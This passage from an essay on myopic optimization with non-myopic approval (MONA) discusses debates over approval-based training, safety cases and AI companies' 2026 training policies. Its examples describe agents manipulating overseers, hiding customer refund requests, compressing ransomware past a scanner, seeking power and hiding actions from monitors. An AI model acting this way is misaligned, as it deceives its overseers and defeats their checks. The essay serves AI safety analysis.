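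Shah also suggested that an overseer could watch a whole attempt and then approve or disapprove of each action. Ngo calls this semi-myopia. He thinks it would recover some of the lost capability but also bring back the danger. If an agent's first ten actions manipulate the overseer into admiring the result, the overseer approves of all ten, and training reinforces them just as ordinary RL would. Shah granted that an overseer who fears manipulation over ten actions should judge sooner. The loan experiment later supported Ngo's concern, since approval based on a frozen model's decisions led the agent to convey nationality again.

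Ngo also doubts that judging actions without seeing their outcomes is enough. To approve of a particular bolt months before a rocket needs it, an overseer has to predict the agent's later work in detail. An overseer who can do that can probably also imagine the agent's later propaganda well enough to fall for it, as in Ngo's example of the AI that writes a book. Ngo expects persuasion to survive a rough prediction better than engineering does, because a rocket fails if a few details are wrong and persuasion usually doesn't. If manipulation were instead the more fragile of the two, an overseer with a rough prediction might still approve useful work without being manipulated. MONA's language-model tasks don't test either possibility, because they last only two steps and no rater had to imagine a long plan.

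### How far a mistake spreads

Shah's main argument for approval was that a small error in a reward can give an agent a reason to do something catastrophic, while a small error in approval is unlikely to. He mentioned a program for a boat-racing game that learned to drive in circles, which a person watching would not have approved of. He admitted that a person handing out the rewards would probably have prevented it too, but he took this as a sign that people find it more natural to judge actions than to assign rewards.

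The plot of land example shows when he is right. Suppose a faulty meter reports the yield of a Built plot as 2.3 instead of 5. A far-sighted agent trained on that reward never builds, because building and then taking appears to return 19.7, less than the 20 from never building. The error about the Built plot changes what the agent does on the Bare plot. Now suppose a myopic agent's scores are all correct except the one for taking on the Built plot, which is also 2.7 too low, at 47.3. The agent still takes there, because demolishing scores only 39.6, and it still builds on the Bare plot, where its scores are correct.

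But the overseer may have made the mistake before working out the scores. An overseer who believes the yield is 2.3 values the Built plot at 23 and scores building at −1 + 0.9 × 23 = 19.7, so the myopic agent doesn't build either. Ngo, who made this reply in general terms, thinks we should measure the error in the process that produces the approval, since one small error there can distort many scores.

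Demski thought the case for myopic training depended on this. He argued that defining myopic training by how it handles rewards means little, since a designer can myopically train an agent to copy a far-sighted one and gain nothing. He thought a more useful definition would cover training in which small errors in the feedback rarely lead to large errors in the outcome, though he wasn't sure how to state it precisely. He would accept an overseer whose answers contain independent errors, but not one whose wrong conclusion about human values affects many answers.

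The camera experiments support Shah's view only when the errors in the approval are independent. When Farquhar and colleagues added random noise to the approval, the one-step agent tended to fail at the task rather than hack. Heath's follow-up, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, includes a setting with deliberately misspecified approval, which is closer to the case that worried Ngo and Demski. Its training runs were too short to show what a competent agent would do with such approval.

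### Whether approval rewards the pursuit of power

Ngo's next example is an agent that collects berries. If the agent is far-sighted and its reward is the number of berries, it has a reason to gain resources and avoid being shut down, because both help with almost any long-term goal. Suppose instead that an overseer approves of whatever they expect to lead to more berries. If the overseer predicts well, they will approve of gaining resources too. Many approval functions wouldn't reward the agent for gaining resources, but Ngo argues that they also wouldn't train it to collect berries well.

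Shah replied that an overseer would disapprove if they saw the agent trying to take over the world to get berries. Ngo answered that a reward can penalize the same behavior, provided the overseer is equally able to notice it in both cases.

Turner objected to drawing conclusions from the algebra. Suppose someone picks every score M at random between 0 and 1. The conversion still produces a reward for which the resulting behavior is optimal, but random behavior isn't a pursuit of power. He also pointed out that some of these rewards must depend on the actions, not only on their results. For example, scores that favor building on the Bare plot and demolishing on the Built plot make a myopic agent alternate forever. A reward that depends only on the resulting state can't make alternating better than every other policy, because the agent should stay in whichever state has the higher reward, and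 if the rewards are equal, its actions make no difference.

This is a good reason not to infer power-seeking from the existence of an equivalent reward, but the berry example relies instead on what an overseer has to approve of to train a capable agent. Turner also argued that many nearly independent judgments would have to fit together before approval produced a dangerous plan. Ngo denied that they would be independent, because the overseer asks each time whether the action will lead to more berries. Turner later said that he had been thinking of agents that reason myopically, while Ngo meant agents that are only trained that way.

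Ngo's condition that the overseer notices bad behavior equally well in both cases doesn't cover bad behavior that nobody notices. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to make money with a computer and discovers ransomware. A scanner catches the malicious code in the agent's outgoing messages. Under ordinary RL, the agent might learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it, because the later profit reinforces the compression. In myopic training, the later profit doesn't reinforce the compression, and an overseer who has never thought about compression has no reason to prefer compressed files.

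The coding and loan experiments are evidence for this difference, since only ordinary RL reinforced the hacks that the raters missed. But the protection fails if the overseer approves a step because they foresee the profit.

### Copying the overseer instead of pleasing them

Hubinger proposed a way to avoid manipulation. His agent learns to copy an idealized overseer. This overseer is a person who can pass parts of a question to copies of themselves, who can do the same in turn. Training scores the agent by how closely its answer matches the one the overseer would have given. The overseer never evaluates what the agent's answer would lead to, so the agent can't improve its score by making the consequences look good.

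Ngo accepted this as a reasonable exception, but he doubted that such an agent could compete with other kinds of AI. One reason for doubt is that, in the plot of land example, an agent that copies the expert who never builds doesn't build either. A myopic agent does build when that expert's returns are used as its approval. Copying also leaves the foresight with the overseer, who has to choose good answers before the agent can learn them.

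In a later discussion, Hubinger agreed that an agent that copied a deceptive overseer would deceive, and he proposed choosing an overseer that wouldn't. He thought the copy would be useful even if the overseer were already safe, because the idealized overseer would be far too slow to consult directly. Safety then depends on finding an overseer that is trustworthy and capable enough, and on how faithfully the agent copies it.

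### What the two sides agreed on

Shah and Ngo agreed that myopic training need not produce myopic cognition. If the scores are the true action values, an agent can better predict its score on an unfamiliar plot of land by working out what the plot will yield, so training can favor agents that plan. Ngo inferred that training on such scores could produce the same dangerous long-term planning as ordinary RL. Shah had never considered myopic cognition a major benefit of myopic training, so his case for myopic training depended on the errors people make when giving feedback.

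By the end, both thought their main disagreement was whether people can judge an action without estimating how good its consequences are. Shah thought people usually do, by relying on habits and rules of thumb. Most people reject killing one person to save five with the organs, and he doubted they reach that judgment by predicting outcomes. Ngo thought people naturally judge outcomes. If an overseer's approval is just a predicted outcome with a value attached, he would rather let the overseer look at the real outcome. He conceded that an overseer might reward good steps of reasoning without considering where they lead, but expected this to be very hard.

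People can give some useful approval without predicting anything. An overseer might know that building on bare land is worthwhile because the neighbors have done well from it, and approve of building without estimating 44 or 41.6. This approval still depends on knowledge about outcomes, but other people acquired that knowledge earlier. Such rules work for familiar choices, and they can also forbid an action that nobody should take, such as seizing control of the world's berries. They help much less in choosing the best of several untried strategies.

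Shah conceded that if the agent is more intelligent than its overseer, the overseer will probably have to focus on consequences. He hoped to avoid that situation with amplification and debate, which would make the overseer and their assistants together more capable than the agent. Ngo had also been assuming a more capable overseer, and he thought the answer would depend on what happens during amplification.

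### Move 37 and the cost in capability

If an overseer has to recognize good actions in advance, the agent will miss some whose value becomes clear only from their results. AlphaGo's Move 37 may be an example. Go gives no reward until the game ends, so a myopic agent would play Move 37 only if its overseer ranked it above every other move.

Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks the example of Move 37 overstates the problem. Lee Sedol was away from the table when AlphaGo made the move, and when he came back he thought about it for a long time rather than treating it as a mistake. Modern Go programs also rate the move as correct, which isn't true of all of AlphaGo's strange moves. But to train a myopic agent to play a move, experts have to prefer it to the alternatives, not just respect it. Filan himself says that people at the time didn't see why Move 37 should be the best move, so they would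 probably have approved more of another one.

Filan finds some of the opening moves that AI introduced more convincing as examples. Such a move looks bad because there seems to be an obvious reply. The AI answers that reply in an unexpected way, and after two or three such exchanges a human player sees that the first move was sound. Filan estimates that ten moves of lookahead are often enough, in a game that typically lasts about 200. An agent that optimized over ten moves and left the rest to human judgment might therefore learn many of these openings.

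An overseer may also be able to recognize a good step that they could never have found. Carlsmith uses this idea in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AIs might fake good behavior during training to gain power later. Suppose you want to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically. You ask an AI for a plan, and then for the next step each time circumstances change. The AI cares only about the reward you give for its latest suggestion, and it isn't powerful enough to seize control of that reward. If you can tell which suggestions are good, it earns the most reward by making good ones. The AI could then help you reach a long-term goal you couldn't have reached alone, even though it has no long-term goals itself.

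The example assumes that you can recognize good steps, which may take more skill than it seems. Suppose 1 in 100 plausible suggestions is good, and you approve 90% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. Out of 10,000 suggestions, you would approve 90 good ones and 495 bad ones, so about 85% of those you approved would be bad. Training makes this worse if it finds the suggestions that look best to you, since some of them will look good because you misjudged them. In the shopping experiment described earlier, people rated a misleading chatbot slightly higher than a better one until they learned what they had bought.

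Carlsmith expects such failures to be fairly mild. An AI that can fool you about whether a plan will work learns to produce plans that look good and fail, rather than plans for taking over. This is close to Shah's claim about small errors and has the same limit, because a convincing plan can do harm that neither you nor the AI was aiming for. Carlsmith also lists reasons to remain pessimistic. The tasks that matter most for safety may be too hard for people even to check. Developers may be unable to build an AI that cares only about the short term, or it may be easy to turn one into a long-term optimizer. Training AIs directly on long-term goals may also work better.

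Lindner told Filan that he hopes for systems well above human level that could, for example, automate research on AI alignment, but he doesn't claim that MONA can match the best possible result of ordinary RL. With MONA, a developer might let an agent work for an hour and judge whether it has a good approach, instead of letting it work for a day and grading the result. He noted that ordinary chatbot training from human feedback already resembles MONA, because it usually optimizes one response at a time.

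No experiment has yet measured how much less capable myopic training makes an agent. Heath's agent with learned approval had too little training to show this, and MONA produced better code than ordinary RL because the measured reward was flawed. In Go the reward is exact, so any win that a myopic agent misses is a real loss. A developer choosing between MONA and ordinary RL for a new task would need to know how far to trust the task's reward, which Farquhar and colleagues expect to become harder to judge as systems become more capable.

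## What a safety case for a myopic AI must then show

A developer who wants to use a myopic agent has to convince other people that it is safe enough. In aviation or nuclear power, the developer would write a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured and defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that AI companies should be able to make such a case that a system is safe enough to develop as well as to release.

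A safety case starts with a claim about a particular system in a particular use, for example that an elevator won't fall while carrying people. That claim is then split into smaller ones, each supported by evidence. A load test shows that the cable holds ten times the permitted weight, a drop test shows that the brake stops the elevator if the cable snaps, and a logbook shows that someone inspects both every year. A critic can challenge the evidence for any of these claims, or look for a way the elevator could fall even if all of them were true.

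### A safety case in three lines

For a myopic agent, the argument seems to need only three lines:

- Training rewards the agent only for its next step.
- The agent therefore has no incentive to pursue a long plan.
- It therefore won't pursue one.

With an ordinary reward, the second line follows from the first. But if the designer adds exact payments for long-run value, the agent takes the same actions as one that looks ahead by itself, so nobody could tell them apart by watching. If the best plan under the original reward involved deceiving an inspector at the third step, exact payments would lead the myopic agent to do the same.

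The agent and the designer together form a far-sighted system, so a safety case must cover the designer, who looks ahead, as well as the agent. The developer can no longer claim that the agent follows no long plans, and must instead show that it follows only plans whose steps the overseer understood and found acceptable.

### What the control-incentive theorem proves

Part of the original argument still holds as a theorem about incentives, Theorem 3.1 in the paper by Farquhar and colleagues. They draw each training method as a causal influence diagram, in which an arrow from one quantity to another means the first directly affects the second. The diagram also marks the agent's decision and the rewards that training counts toward that decision. They use an earlier criterion from Tom Everitt and colleagues, under which an agent has an incentive to control a quantity exactly when a path of arrows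 runs from the decision, through that quantity, to a reward that counts.

Under ordinary RL, an action affects the next state, which affects the one after it, and so on to the end of the task. Each state also affects the reward at its own step, and all these rewards count toward the agent's objective. Every later state and reward therefore lies on a path from the action to that objective, so the agent has an incentive to control all of them.

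Under MONA, the agent's objective includes only the current reward and the current approval. The action affects both through its immediate result. It also affects later states and rewards, but those don't affect the objective. The agent therefore has an incentive to control the current state, reward and approval, but nothing later.

In the plot of land example, a myopic agent would get the same score for constructing a building even if it burned down one step later.

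The proof assumes the diagram is correct, so a developer has to show that it matches the real training process. If the overseer waits to see an action's results before setting the approval, later states affect the current approval. The diagram then needs an arrow from those states to the current approval, and by the same criterion the agent has an incentive to control those states.

Even a correct diagram doesn't show for certain how the agent will behave. Farquhar and colleagues write in an appendix titled "No Guarantees" that MONA doesn't rule out multi-step hacks, even with perfect optimization, because an agent can still set one up by luck.

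An agent with no incentive to do something may also have no incentive to avoid it. If a harmless action and the first step of a hack get the same score, the theorem doesn't determine which one the agent takes. Farquhar and colleagues expect strategies that the overseer doesn't understand to have extra disadvantages, which would usually lead the agent to avoid them, but this isn't part of the proof.

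### An agent paid for steps toward profit

Suppose an agent runs an online shop. At each step, its reward is the profit from that step plus the overseer's approval for the action's expected effect on later profit. Customers send refund requests to an inbox that the staff read. The agent can move the requests to a folder that nobody reads, which takes working time and so lowers that step's profit by 1. A month later, it can close every request more than 30 days old. This looks like a routine cleanup, but it adds 40 to profit because the shop never pays those refunds.

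Leaving the requests in the inbox scores 0. The table shows the undiscounted score for moving them when the safety case is sound and when it has one of six faults.

| Fault in the safety case | Score for moving the requests | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | Leaves them |
| Training also credits the move with the later profit | −1 + 40 = 39 | Moves them |
| The agent has kept a 5% weight on later profit | −1 + 0.05 × 40 = 1 | Moves them |
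| The overseer sets approval after seeing the later profit | −1 + 40 = 39 | Moves them |
| The agent convinces the overseer that the new folder will bring 5 in extra sales | −1 + 5 = 4 | Moves them |
| The overseer foresees the 40 and approves | −1 + 40 = 39 | Moves them |
| The developer has refitted approval to the profits of earlier agents | −1 + 40 = 39 | Moves them |

In the first row, the overseer has no reason to expect more profit from a new folder, even though it hasn't detected a hack. MONA therefore helps a safety case because the developer doesn't have to list every hack in advance. But the developer does have to rule out all six faults.

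### Evidence about the agent

A developer can fairly easily show that training credits only one step by reading the training code and testing it. One test is to process a recorded episode twice, with different rewards at the later steps. If the update for the first step changes, later rewards are affecting it. Many RL methods train a second model to predict later rewards and add its predictions to an action's score, so a developer who forgot to limit that model to one step would let later rewards affect the update.

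The developer also has to check every stage of training. A model that first learned to complete long tasks under ordinary RL was rewarded for long plans, and a final round of MONA may not remove what it learned. A longer horizon also weakens the case. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* notes that an agent can game approval if it plans how to influence that approval over many steps. With a four-step horizon, the shop agent could use three steps to win the overseer's trust and the fourth to exploit it.

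It is much harder to show that the trained agent has no longer-term aim of its own. Before any of this training starts, a language model has already learned from text by and about people with long-term aims. Farquhar and colleagues add that a model may pursue hacks that its RL training doesn't directly encourage if developers succeed in giving it a "character".

An agent that is almost myopic can still be unsafe when the stakes are high, because even a small remaining concern for later profit could change what it does. The shop agent moves the requests if it gives later profit a weight above 2.5%, since 0.025 × 40 = 1. If the trick were worth 4,000 instead of 40, a weight above 0.025% would be enough.

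The developer could test for such aims by giving the agent chances to accept a slightly lower score now for a large benefit later, with no approval for doing so. But 1,000 tests without a failure would only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3 in 1,000. An agent that met 10,000 such situations in a year could still fail about 30 times. If the agent recognizes the tests and behaves differently in them, even this limit may not hold outside the tests.

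Looking inside the model could provide evidence of a different kind. Anthropic's researchers found a planned rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku this way. But a safety case must show that the model contains no long-term plans at all, which is much harder than finding one.

### Evidence about the overseer

To show that approval doesn't depend on outcomes, the developer mainly needs good records. The system can lock each approval before anyone learns what the action led to, and log what the overseer had seen by then. The overseer can still use everything that happened before the action. For example, if last week's price cut lost money, the overseer can consider that when judging today's proposal for another. But the overseer can't go back and lower the approval for last week's cut, because this would give the agent an incentive to influence how its actions turn out.

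If the developer repeatedly refits approval to the profits of earlier agents, this amounts to policy iteration and leads, though more slowly, toward the plans that ordinary RL would find. A dated record of every change to the approval, with the reason for it, would help show that this hasn't happened.

The record should also cover how the developer chose which agent to release. Suppose the developer trains 20 agents, and each has an independent 5% chance of picking up the refund trick by accident. The chance that at least one of them uses it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. In that case, if the trick raises profit more than the other differences between the agents do, a developer who releases the most profitable agent will release one that uses the trick. This would happen even if training were perfectly myopic.

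MONA also doesn't remove the incentive to mislead the overseer within a single step. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to shrink the step until the overseer can evaluate it accurately and it is safely smaller than a step in which the agent could do unacceptable damage. They think this could severely constrain strongly superhuman systems, and nobody knows how short the steps would have to be.

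A step in their sense ends when the agent gets a reward or a response from the environment that it could act on, so an hour of work with a web browser contains many steps. If the developer trains on the whole hour as a unit, the agent has ordinary RL incentives within that hour.

The developer can estimate a workable step length by having a separate team write harmful steps and counting how many the overseer approves. Suppose the overseer approves 1 in 200 harmful emails, 1 in 20 harmful hours of work and 1 in 4 harmful days of work. A developer who can tolerate only 1 in 100 must limit the agent to one email at a time. The estimate is reliable only if the agent is no better at deception than the team that wrote the tests. If the agent will be allowed to explain itself, the developer should also run the tests with explanations attached, since Farquhar and colleagues warn that explanations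 can make single-step hacking more likely.

Very short steps create another problem, because the overseer sees less in each step and has to predict more. An email to one supplier is easy to read, but its value depends on the hundred emails that follow. Some tasks may have no step length at which the overseer can both check the step and judge where it leads, and then the safety case fails.

Finally, the overseer can approve of the refund trick without being fooled, because an overseer who only estimates profit will correctly conclude that the trick adds 40. Many actions that gain the agent power can win approval in the same way, as Ngo argued with his berry collector. The developer can test for this by mixing profitable but harmful steps with ordinary ones and checking which ones the overseer approves.

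The developer could also require the overseer to explain where each expected gain will come from. An overseer who expects another 40 in profit but can't explain why would give no approval for it. This would help when the overseer expects a high reward but doesn't foresee the bad way the agent would get it. It would also make the agent less useful, because the overseer would have to turn down some good ideas whose gains it can't explain.

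The safety case needs all six premises to hold. If a reviewer were 95% confident in each, and their failures were independent, the chance that all six hold would be only about 74%. The failures probably aren't independent, because an overseer who is easy to mislead is also likely to endorse harmful plans. The agent might be safe even if a premise is false, but the developer would need another argument to show it.

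### What developers ask for in practice

AI companies have mostly relied on other arguments. In 2024, Anthropic wrote that the cleanest argument that current models wouldn't cause a catastrophe was probably that they lacked the capability. It added that it wasn't yet obvious how to rule out certain threats once AI systems have sophisticated strategic abilities. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison of company policies, quotes a requirement for an "affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them to acceptable levels. A developer could use the theorem about control incentives in such a case, but the requirement doesn't mention myopia.

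OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before release for models that reach the High capability level, and also during development for models that reach the Critical level, whether or not OpenAI plans to release them. In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might be at the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company kept its largest planned RL run on hold while it tested its safeguards and gathered more evidence of alignment.

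In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and said that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier RL run continues. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unanticipated complexity.

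The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI's guidelines apply to RL training and not to deployment. People and AI agents are supposed to check the training data for tasks that a model could exploit, and graders should penalize models that exploit them. Sandboxes should contain the model, and monitors should catch misbehavior during training. In *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, 卜 writes that someone from another team must also write a dissent that looks for weaknesses in the argument. The training team must answer it, and any senior reviewer can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must start a plan to pause all affected runs.

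Neither report mentions a limit on how many steps training may credit. Companies don't publish all their safety arguments, so an unpublished safety case might rely on myopia. But in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI gives a different basis for its current approach. It says it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research, so it depends heavily on restricting what models can access and do. It now considers training frontier models responsible only without live internet access.

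Much of this is patching, which Farquhar and colleagues say depends on four assumptions, namely that the overseer can tell when behavior is bad, that the designer can fix it without breaking the agent, that someone can switch the agent off and replace it, and that all this happens before the agent does serious damage. OpenAI's vetoes and automatic pauses help with the last two, but the first remains doubtful. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two organizations hadn't verified this.

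The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, calls the guidelines a good list to aspire to, but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. One of his concerns is that the guidelines rely on enumerating risks. The theorem about control incentives helps here because it also applies to multi-step hacks that nobody has thought of. But its premises are still a list, and a developer could overlook something that belongs on it.

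A myopic safety case would also require companies to change how they train their agents. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks. The company paused internal access after the model failed in ways that existing evaluations had missed, then restored limited access after adding new evaluations and monitoring whole sequences of actions. OpenAI says that such a model's persistence gives it more opportunities to take unwanted actions. Better documentation can't make a model meet the one-step premise if training credits its early actions with the result of a long task, as ordinary RL does.

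### Advice against using MONA yet

Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025 because they thought those systems were too weak, and their uses too low-stakes, to justify giving up performance. They advised developers to improve monitoring and the detection of reward hacking first.

They expected this advice to hold only until models look capable of copying themselves. After that, they wrote, developers should presume that some important reward hacks will go undetected or be impossible to patch, and MONA may then be necessary, though not sufficient. They also made an exception for current systems when a developer can't tolerate even a low rate of disguised failures and doesn't trust the monitor to find them all.

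It is unclear whether they would give the same advice in late 2026. Their assumption that agents are weak and used in low-stakes ways has become harder to defend. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were involved in a hack of the AI platform Hugging Face, and the company has since told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents. These incidents show that agents can now do more damage, but they don't show that MONA would have prevented them or that a myopic agent could do the same work.

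Farquhar and colleagues advise companies that keep using ordinary, full-horizon RL not to include a monitor's score in the reward unless they are willing to tolerate hidden reasoning. They compare training against a weak monitor to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive. Penalizing the hacks that a monitor catches can teach an agent to hack in ways the monitor misses.

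OpenAI's guidelines partly avoid this problem by barring automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning, so training doesn't directly reward the model for disguising it. But OpenAI also tells developers to tune graders to penalize models that exploit their training tasks. Under ordinary RL, a model can avoid that penalty by no longer exploiting the tasks or by exploiting them in ways the grader can't detect.
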